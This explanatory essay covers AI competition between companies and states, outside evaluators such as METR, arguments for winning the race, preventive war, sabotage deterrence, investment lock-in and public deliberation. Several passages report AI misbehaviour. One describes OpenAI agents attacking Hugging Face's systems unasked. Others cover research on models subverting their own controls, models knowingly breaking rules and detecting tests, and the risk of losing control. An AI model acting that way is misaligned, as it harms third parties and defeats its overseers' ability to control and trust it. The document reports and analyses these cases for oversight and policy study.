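An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the most relevant state law, California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has survived. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In 2026 OpenAI published a governance framework explaining how it complies with that law and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Some of the continuing pressure to override state laws comes from industry. Mowshowitz describes a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules, and doubts that it would clearly be better than no bill.

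The White House has since moved partway back toward oversight. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Unlike Biden's compulsory reporting duty, the pledge is voluntary.

These decisions removed an outside check on developers, but they do not show that developers became less careful. Biden's order was in force in May 2024 and did not prevent OpenAI from compressing its testing of GPT-4o into a week, so the order's later repeal cannot have caused that.

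### China has kept its rules

China's government has added requirements for AI companies since 2023 while competing with the United States. Companies must get models certified before public release, and since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks. Certification slows releases, but Beijing kept it even as Chinese companies drew close to the leading American ones.

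This counts against the idea that the race forces every government to abandon regulation. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, because many of the Chinese rules concern political content, fraud and privacy, and the framework in which government-backed experts discuss loss of control is voluntary. Regulators also softened the generative AI rules before adopting them in 2023, exempting research and internal use and relaxing a requirement that training data be accurate. They wanted to encourage innovation as well as control it, so economic ambition has weakened some safety rules in China too.

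### Rivalry over outside evaluators

Competition can also raise standards. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

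The best test so far of whether competition has shortened safety margins concerns outside evaluators. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). Demand for closer scrutiny grew that summer after a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer with no rivals could have made the same mistake, so the breach is not itself evidence about competition.

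In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Within days Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes his promise as a response to Anthropic's. If so, Anthropic's commitment led its main rival to offer evaluators more access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

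OpenAI signed up four organizations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own controls. Transluce has six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-like". Its staff can read models' raw reasoning and review unpublished tests, but OpenAI decides whether they get anything more. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often its most capable. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

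Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen access over time (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the safety program as fulfilling the White House accord and left out Altman's earlier promise. Rivalry seems to have increased what OpenAI promised more than what it did, though the company still opened itself to more outside scrutiny than the law required.

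### How much margin reviewers found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports give the best outside view of how much safety margin is left. In the reports, Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. Between February and August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the new estimate as their best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well.

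Such a margin shrinks as models improve unless safeguards improve too. METR called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the private version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, and METR wrote it from the Risk Report alone, before its staff had the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no cuts.

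In May 2026 METR agreed that the risk from AI automating AI research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. The report relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

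These reviews describe a safety margin that still existed in mid-2026 but was shrinking. They do not show how large it would have been without competition, since a monopolist's models would also have grown more capable, though perhaps more slowly.

The reviews do show competition limiting what the public can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect its commercial lead, and if faster progress is dangerous, they may protect the public too. Either way, readers have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

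### What would show that rivalry was the cause

A good test of whether competition has shortened safety margins would start by measuring those margins. Days of testing are easy to count but can mislead, because a week of automated tests may find more than a month of manual ones. Researchers would also need to know how many hours experts spent trying to break a model, how much the tested version differed from the released one, and which known faults the developer left unfixed. Some of the most important factors can't yet be measured reliably. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the existing tests.

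Researchers would then need a sudden change in competition that had nothing to do with safety, such as a rival's surprise release, and a similar product that the change didn't affect. Suppose a rival launches a strong coding model, and a developer cuts testing of its next coding model from 40 days to 15. Over the same period, it cuts testing of its video model, which faces no new rival, from 40 days to 30. Better methods might explain the ten days saved on both. The extra 15 days cut from the coding model's testing would be a rough estimate of the effect of competition, provided testing times for the two products had been following similar trends beforehand. One case would prove little, so researchers would need many, chosen before anyone knew how the tests had turned out.

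Internal records would help establish whether competition was the motive. Minutes showing that executives had moved a launch forward because of a competitor, and that the safety team had asked for more time, would be strong evidence. To separate the effects of Chinese and American competition, researchers would also need to know which rival's release the executives were reacting to. Embedded evaluators could collect some of this evidence if their agreements let them see decisions about launch dates and publish their findings.

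The events of 2026 will make it harder to measure how competition affects safety margins. Cotra reports that after that summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety. They were still competing as closely as ever. A simple comparison of safety before and after 2026 might therefore show that margins grew during an intense race, without showing that the companies were responding to the incidents.

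## The case for winning the race, and how it could provoke war

People who want the United States to win the AI race mostly accept that racing is dangerous, but argue that losing would be worse and that a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful than one with a rival close behind. Their critics answer that a lead big enough to let the United States dominate China would give China a reason to attack before the United States had secured it. Both arguments depend on whether a lead in AI can become a decisive strategic advantage.

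### The argument for winning

Part of the case is that lost ground in AI may be impossible to regain. The Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, contrasts AI with the Cold War missile race, in which the United States could always have closed a gap by building missiles faster. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, who expects each generation of AI to help build the next. A country that fell behind would be working with worse tools than its rival, and Brose thinks it might never catch up. (Anduril sells AI weapons, so it would gain from a government that believed this.)

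In his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to explain how such a lead could become military dominance. An American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army, the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. If superintelligence packed a century of military progress into a decade, he argues, a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage.

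Supporters of winning also fear what an authoritarian winner would do. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner expects that a dictator with obedient robots would face neither danger and could stay in power for good. He prefers democracy because it can correct its mistakes, not because he considers American values superior. He says he does not know which values are right.

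Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would also improve safety. He thinks developers may need to stop for about six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control systems much smarter than themselves. A country could use part of a two-year lead for this pause, but would not dare to pause with a lead of only two months. He considers a treaty fanciful because each side would have too much to gain by breaking it. Instead, he wants the United States to get well ahead and then impose safety rules on everyone else, much as it promoted nuclear nonproliferation.

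Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy in 2024, an "entente" of democracies. The allies would secure their own supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported them. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and the democracies had no serious rival.

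In May 2026 his company suggested how large the lead should be. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, so China cannot match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has done little, and Chinese models are a few months behind but cheaper and more widely used. Anthropic argues that such a close race would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects China to cooperate on safety more readily if China is far behind.

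### Whether a lead would last

Self-improving AI does not by itself make a lead permanent. Suppose a leader takes 12 months to double its AI's ability, then six months to double it again, then three, because each generation speeds up work on the next. A follower goes through the same stages six months later. If both start at an ability of 1, the leader is at 2 after 12 months and the follower is at about 1.4. After 21 months, the leader is at 8 and the follower is at about 2.8. The leader's AI has gone from 1.4 times as capable as the follower's to 2.8 times, but the follower will still reach 8 six months after the leader did.

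Brose is therefore right that a follower would not catch up while the leader kept accelerating. But the follower's lag in time would not grow, and it would start to close the gap in ability once the leader's progress slowed. The six-month lead would be decisive only if the leader used it to stop the follower, by force or threats.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that supporters of racing imagine a single threshold beyond which AI dominates everything less advanced. But progress may be more continuous. If AI improved in numbered levels, level 30 might dominate level 15 without dominating level 29. The number of levels in a lead of a few months depends on how sharply AI progress accelerates, which nobody knows.

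A leader could extend its lead if it had much more compute. Anthropic argues that compute lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which get more out of the compute. It cites an estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. But the best Chinese models are only months behind, even though the United States already has far more compute than China.

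Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them abroad and copy American models. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because American law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. Other laboratories train their models on answers collected from American models through thousands of fake accounts, a technique known as distillation.

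If Anthropic is right about this, the 12-to-24-month lead depends on stopping the copying, which will be hard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, the highest of which could withstand a determined attack by a major state. They put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 and doubted that quick fixes could raise them to four or five. A state that stole a model's weights would erase the lead in quality at once, but it would still need chips to run the model. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. The leader would keep a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the Gulf War comparison implies.

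Leads have also been fragile in practice. Duncan reports in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test in the technology race* that American companies appeared comfortably ahead for months before a wave of Chinese releases narrowed the gap in 2026.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner is right that a longer lead would make it easier to be cautious, since a country three months ahead cannot stop for six months and stay ahead. But a longer lead over China wouldn't necessarily make American companies more cautious. OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o when Chinese developers were many months behind, because its closest competitors were American. OpenAI and Anthropic are still close rivals, so neither has much room to slow down without falling behind the other, however far the United States is ahead of China.

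The government could turn a national lead into time for safety by making all the leading companies slow down together. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to, and they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intended. Companies sometimes slow down on their own. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though that is much less than the six months Aschenbrenner had in mind.

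How a country gets its lead also matters. Suppose the United States would reach some dangerous level of AI in 24 months at its normal pace, and China in 30. If the United States doubled its speed, it would get there in 12 months, 18 months ahead of China. It could then pause for a year of safety work and still be six months ahead. It would move beyond the dangerous level on the same date as it would have at its normal pace, but with the safety work concentrated at the end.

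This plan could be an improvement, because safety researchers may learn more from the most capable models than from weaker ones, and capable models can do some of the research themselves. But it fails if China speeds up too, or if the Americans do not stop when they are supposed to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that doubling the pace halves the time researchers have with each generation of models. There would also be less time for laws, treaties and public debate, which better models do little to speed up.

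Export controls avoid this problem because they lengthen the lead by slowing the rival. Anthropic relies on them more than Aschenbrenner does, which makes its version of the safety argument stronger. But the controls have already contributed to a security dilemma with China.

### How a better model becomes military power

The coalition in the Gulf War had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them. A country with a lead in AI models would have to do some of the same work before that lead could win a war. Anthropic says a government can field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". This is plausible for hacking, where the model is most of the weapon, but it is hard to reconcile with how slowly the Pentagon certifies new models.

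Other kinds of fighting still require large quantities of drones, missiles and ammunition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that AI will quickly produce military dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why supporters of racing treat model ability as decisive while neglecting manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. China is strong in several of these areas. Fortune (2026) reports that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots, compared with 34,200 in the United States.

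Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would solve robotics, after which robot factories could produce millions of weapons. That may be right in the long run, but factories take time to build and are easy to see from space, so a rival would have some warning.

A decisive advantage over China would also require overcoming its nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and cheap interceptors could stop any remaining missiles. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks the defender could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. AI might also make some nuclear forces easier to protect.

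The arithmetic of nuclear deterrence supports Fearon's argument. If a country has 500 warheads and an attack destroys 98% of them, ten survive. If missile defenses stop eight of those, the attacker could still lose two cities. It cannot rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to risk those cities on a prediction. Even a government with far better AI than its rival could find that risk unacceptable.

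Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to be confident that deterrence would work, and an equally good reason to question Aschenbrenner's confidence that it would fail.

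### Whether the winner would control what it built

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. But they point out that an AI able to defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it. To be decisive, it would also need an edge over every other advanced AI of its time, so its abilities would probably have to rise very fast. That would leave little time to work out how to control it or to check that the control methods still work. Losing control is therefore most likely under the same conditions that would make winning decisive.

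This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a sudden leap to dominance. It is less serious for Anthropic's paper, which describes a continuing contest with no finish line and calls for a lead of a year or two. But Anthropic also expects AI to speed up its own development and hopes for a lead that keeps growing, so the problem still partly applies.

If the AI did obey its makers, a few executives or officials would have enormous power over their own country. A coup normally needs soldiers who will go along with it, but obedient machines would remove that need. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would make the project fast and secret, leaving Congress and the public little chance to set limits. Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitution would prevent abuse. The United States has elections, courts and a free press, and someone who had to choose could reasonably prefer an American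 winner to a Chinese one. But Aschenbrenner values democracy for its ability to correct mistakes, and secrecy would prevent people outside the project from finding and correcting its mistakes.

Katzke and Futerman show how a government might go ahead anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it considers equally disastrous. A government that cared only about national survival would build it. However, the calculation assumes that China's choice does not depend on America's. If an American project made China more likely to build superintelligence as well, the 10% would leave out much of the danger.

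### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence could go wrong in three ways: a rival could win it, it could lead to war, or humans could lose control of AI. The argument for winning mainly addresses the first. Entering the race doesn't guarantee preventing even that, since at most one country can win.

War could start without anyone planning it. Faster weapons leave less time to decide in a crisis, which makes it tempting to hand decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated nuclear launch, and a weaker power that feared a surprise attack might want something similar. The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but other nuclear powers might not follow.

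AI also makes it harder to know which country is stronger. Satellites let each side count the other's missiles, which ended the Cold War belief in a missile gap, but they cannot show what a secret AI model can do. A country may also not know that hackers have already disabled some of its systems. Two governments could then enter a confrontation both expecting to win.

On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues cite recent cases of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to complete a task, and evidence that the best models can often tell when someone is testing them. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These estimates are guesses about something no one has observed at full strength, but it is hard to dismiss them all as outsiders' worries.

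Going faster cannot reduce all three dangers. It lowers the chance that China wins only if China does not speed up in reply, and it leaves less time for control research either way. If it produces a commanding lead, it also gives China more to fear.

### Why a rival might strike first

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state on the verge of a decisive lead would be in great danger of attack. Its rival would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent and be at the winner's mercy. Resistance would be useless once the leader had superintelligence, so the rival would have to act before then. It might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centers and chip factories. In one war game about such a race, states falling behind regularly went to war with the leader.

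Whether a rival attacks can depend on how likely it thinks the leader is to dominate it. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that the leader will soon do so. An attack would cut that to 20% but add a 20% chance of nuclear war. If the rival regards domination and nuclear war as equally ruinous, attacking lowers its total risk from 50% to 40%. Now suppose it sees only a 10% chance of domination, which the same attack would cut to 4%. Attacking would raise its total risk from 10% to 24%, so it would wait.

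Americans who predict an "eternal 1991" or complete dominance therefore give Chinese planners a reason to move from the second estimate toward the first. Amodei may have meant to reassure democracies, but Katzke and Futerman quote him to show what China would have to fear.

They see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger. China might fail to notice how important superintelligence was, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs huge data centers and a lot of power. Or China might think it could still win, but it would believe that only in a close race, where the United States would have no lead time to use for safety work.

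Better security does not solve the problem. Chinese spies could still steal American models, which would erase the lead. The Soviet Union obtained important secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its precautions. But if security does stop the theft, China loses its easiest way to keep up, and attacking becomes more attractive. Washington would have to protect its models well enough to stay ahead without convincing Beijing that force was its only option.

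### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 to use this fear to keep the peace. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", each major power would threaten to disable any rival's attempt to build a dominant AI. It would begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because neither would survive it.

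The proposal has a real attraction. It could slow the most dangerous projects without requiring trust or a treaty, and it would give researchers more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it deserves study for this reason, but they raise several doubts:

- Sabotage may not work. States have seldom managed to do severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks, even during wars, and companies will use AI to improve their defenses. If only missiles could stop a project, the last resort would become the only one.
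- A government might wrongly believe that its rival was training a forbidden model and attack a data center that was doing something else.
- Deterrence requires every leader to know where the limit is and to believe the threat. Nuclear weapons either explode or do not, whereas AI improves gradually and has no obvious point at which a rival would be entitled to act.
- Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without giant data centers, so the threat could only delay them.

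Another critique, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject the idea outright, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater. The proposal looks most useful as a short-term measure while governments negotiate something better. If it were permanent, leaders would have to judge their rivals' AI correctly year after year, with much less information than they have about nuclear weapons.

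### Reasons to doubt a preventive war

There are good reasons to think that neither China nor the United States would attack the other over AI. Rendall and colleagues note that most leaders have never seen anything like superintelligence and may regard it as science fiction. An attack might also fail, since a country can rebuild data centers and keep copies of its models elsewhere. And a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear retaliation to stop a company from training software that looks harmless.

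History gives some support to these doubts. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

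Leaders who think superintelligence is fantasy will not start a war over it, but they will not take much care to control it either. If they came to take the danger seriously, they might become both more careful and more willing to fight.

For now, China has much better options than war. Its models are only months behind, its companies can learn from American ones, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes its government as more interested in using AI across the economy than in reaching AGI. China therefore has little reason to fear imminent domination. A secure American lead of 12 to 24 months would take away some of those options, so the policy most likely to give developers time to work on safety would also make the current peace less acceptable to Beijing.

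A war involving AI would more likely start over Taiwan than with an attack on a data center in Texas. China already claims the island. American export controls have cut China off from many of the advanced chips made there, so China would lose less than the United States if a blockade or an invasion stopped production. Either government would have one more reason to use force over Taiwan if it believed that chips would decide who dominated the century.

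## Why the debate might have to come before the money

A government that has staked its security on winning the AI race is unlikely to ask its citizens whether anyone should have built the most powerful systems. Supporters of early public deliberation therefore want it before companies and governments commit money. They can argue that spending is hard to reverse, that waiting can reveal whether a project is worth its cost, and that people exposed to a grave risk deserve a say in it. These arguments are independent and imply different deadlines for the debate.

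### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car (Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in gasoline. Today everyone can see the harms, but so much depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too.

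Lock-in is the state in which past spending, contracts and dependence make a choice hard to reverse. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit fix their choices. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) cites Winner to explain why it studies the early congressional hearings on AI.

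Collingridge's response to the dilemma was that people who cannot predict a technology's effects should prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply. That usually means low fixed costs, several technologies in use at once, and many small units instead of a few huge ones. According to Genus and Stirling, he found that long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure all made mistakes harder to correct. He was writing about projects such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle, but a data center for training frontier models also has all four features.

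He also thought competition between companies or states made technology harder to control, because competitors who imagine the same future try to reach it faster and stop looking for alternatives. His idea of the "hedging circle" came from energy planning. Planners built power stations to meet generous forecasts of demand, consumers used more because supply had grown, and the growth seemed to prove the forecasts right. Something similar could happen with AI. A company that has built too many data centers has a reason to fill them by adding cheap AI features to its products, and can then cite the extra use as proof that it needed the data centers.

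Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If the mistakes are likely to be small, or a problem is urgent, it can make sense to commit early to one approach. This is a fair criticism of Collingridge, who claimed that people could judge flexibility without predicting anything. It does less to weaken the case for caution about frontier AI, because many of the people building it predict that the worst mistakes could be catastrophic.

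*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real but often more manageable than the dilemma suggests. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads but later cleaned them up. Regulators could catch up because they understood how the pollutants caused harm and because the damage was mostly gradual. The article warns that catching up works only when natural systems don't suddenly collapse. Later correction is therefore a reasonable plan for biased hiring software, but a poor one for a system that might escape human control.

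### What $3 trillion of commitments locks in

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's breakdown of $1.3 trillion for future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Alphabet's share was more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier. In February, the rating agency Moody's had put the five companies' total at $969 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The two totals may not cover the same items, and not all of the $3 trillion is for data centers, but the commitments have clearly grown very fast.

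Companies can't easily get out of these contracts. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) warns that if demand for AI disappoints, companies could be left paying for capacity that is "difficult to shed". Oracle has promised $260 billion for leases that had not yet begun, most of which last 15 to 19 years. It has told investors that these leases may not match its customer contracts, so it could owe rent on a data center after the customer has left.

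However, a data center does not lock in any one kind of AI. The same chips can train a frontier model, run an existing model for office workers or search for new drugs. If a legislature banned the training of more powerful models, companies could still rent out their computers for other work, though they would lose money if they had counted on better models to attract customers. Chips also become outdated long before a 30-year lease ends, so the companies will have to decide several times what to put in the buildings.

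The $1.3 trillion in rent is also less than it seems, because spread evenly over 20 years it comes to $65 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Graylin estimates American technology companies plan to spend on AI each year. The leases would not force the five companies as a group to keep building more powerful systems, although a company as indebted as Oracle has less room to change course.

The stronger lock-in is political. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they bring in, so a rule that delayed their revenue would hurt them more than it would have two years ago. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that some companies also guarantee the bills of customers with weaker finances, which spreads the losses if AI sells badly. Landlords, lenders, construction workers, chipmakers and towns that collect taxes from data centers all gain a reason to oppose restrictions. According to *Social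 Control of Technological Risks*, regulators usually arrive after a technology has gained supporters with a stake in its growth. Officials can also get stuck in their habits. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes this cognitive and institutional lock-in from lock-in caused by expensive equipment.

Some steps in AI development are much harder to reverse than a lease. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Training a dangerous model is also partly irreversible, even if the company keeps it private, because spies might steal it. Building a data center doesn't release weights or create a dangerous model, but it makes a later halt more fragile, since a company that already has the chips could resume training within days.

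The lock-in argument therefore supports holding a debate before anyone trains or releases a system that could do irreversible harm. It is a weaker reason to debate every data center before it is built. Governments could keep their later options open more easily by attaching conditions to subsidies and contracts. For example, a company could agree in advance to receive no compensation if the law later limits what it may train. It is too late to hold a debate before the first $3 trillion of investment, but governments could still attach such conditions to the next $3 trillion.

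### What waiting is worth

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Economists who study irreversible investments conclude that a project should generally be expected to do better than break even before anyone commits to it, because committing gives up the chance to learn first.

Suppose a project costs 100. There is a 60% chance that it works and is worth 180, and a 40% chance that it is worth nothing. Building it now yields 0.6 × 180 − 100 = 8 on average. Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal whether it works, but would add 10 to the cost of building. The investor would then build only if the project would work, which yields 0.6 × (180 − 110) = 42 on average. Waiting is worth 34 more because it avoids spending 100 on a failure.

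Now suppose that waiting gives a rival a chance q of taking the prize, and that building now would prevent this. Waiting then yields 42 × (1 − q), which is more than 8 as long as q is below 81%. If the rival's victory also does 50 of damage, waiting yields 42 − 92q, and the limit falls to 37%. So a country that only wants the profits from AI can justify waiting even at quite a high risk of losing them, while a country that fears domination can justify it only if the risk is much lower.

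A year of research and debate would rarely settle the matter completely. If the evidence pointed the right way only 80% of the time, waiting would yield 24.8 instead of 42, before accounting for the rival. The table shows the highest chance of losing the prize at which waiting is still worthwhile.

| | Losing means only missing the prize | Losing also costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth | 81% | 37% |
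| The evidence is right 80% of the time | 68% | 22% |

Waiting for evidence would not be worthwhile, even without a rival, if the evidence were right less than about 60% of the time. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what people will learn from it. Safety researchers might learn whether their methods work on stronger models. Public deliberation can show which uses and risks people would accept once they had heard the evidence. That is useful to investors too, since a project that works can still fail if the public rejects it.

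These limits also depend heavily on the assumption that building now keeps the rival from winning. If it only halves the rival's chance, and the rival's victory still means a loss of 50, building now yields 8 − 79q. That is worse than waiting at every value of q, because a country that builds early and loses anyway has also wasted its 100. With several capable competitors and leads of only a few months, halving the rival's chance may be a more realistic assumption than eliminating it.

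The damage a failed project could do is another reason to wait. If a failure did 50 of damage, building now would yield −12 on average, whereas waiting would avoid the damage and still yield 42. But waiting offers no protection if a rival builds the same faulty system, so Tan thinks a shared catastrophe would not slow a race. He describes earlier research by the economist Helen Weeds in which enough uncertainty led both competitors to hold back, like marathon runners who pace each other before the final sprint. Tan doubts this would happen with AGI because he assumes the winner takes nearly everything.

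Small trials are a middle course between building and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, recommends them before large commitments. A trial costs money, but the company learns from it and gains skills it would not get by waiting. In the example, suppose a trial costs 15 whatever it reveals, takes no extra time and keeps the rival from getting ahead. It would yield 0.6 × 80 − 15 = 33. That is less than the 42 from waiting without a rival, but more than waiting yields once q exceeds 21%. Governments could similarly fund limited uses of AI while holding back contracts for much more powerful systems.

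The same paper notes that a sequence of decisions has option value only if the investor can choose differently later. This also applies to public deliberation. If a government holds a citizens' assembly after signing the contracts, or ignores any answer except yes, it accepts the delay but gains no option.

### Who should have a say

The legitimacy argument would apply even if nobody learned anything by waiting. In "Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy" (1989), the philosopher Joshua Cohen argued that a decision is democratically legitimate only if it could come from free and reasoned agreement among equals. People have to give one another reasons, and the rich and powerful get no extra say. Under his account, if people still disagree after the discussion, they vote.

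Decisions about frontier AI fall far short of this ideal. A developer's customers choose to use its models, and its investors choose to risk their money. But a farmer in Peru who does neither could still die if the company lost control of a superintelligence, and nobody has to justify that risk to the farmer.

Every driver puts strangers at risk without asking them. Most societies accept this because the risk from each driver is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected lawmakers set the speed limits. The legitimacy argument must therefore be that the public should be able to set the rules, not that each person should have a veto, which would rule out driving as well as superintelligence. The argument gets stronger as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to escape.

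It is hard to say which public should deliberate. Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge for wanting affected people to take part without explaining how to identify them. A superintelligence that escaped control would affect everyone on Earth, but most people cannot vote in the United States or China. An American citizens' assembly could make a decision more legitimate to Americans, but it would not give a farmer in Peru any say. This is a reason to involve other countries, but it doesn't justify denying Americans a say.

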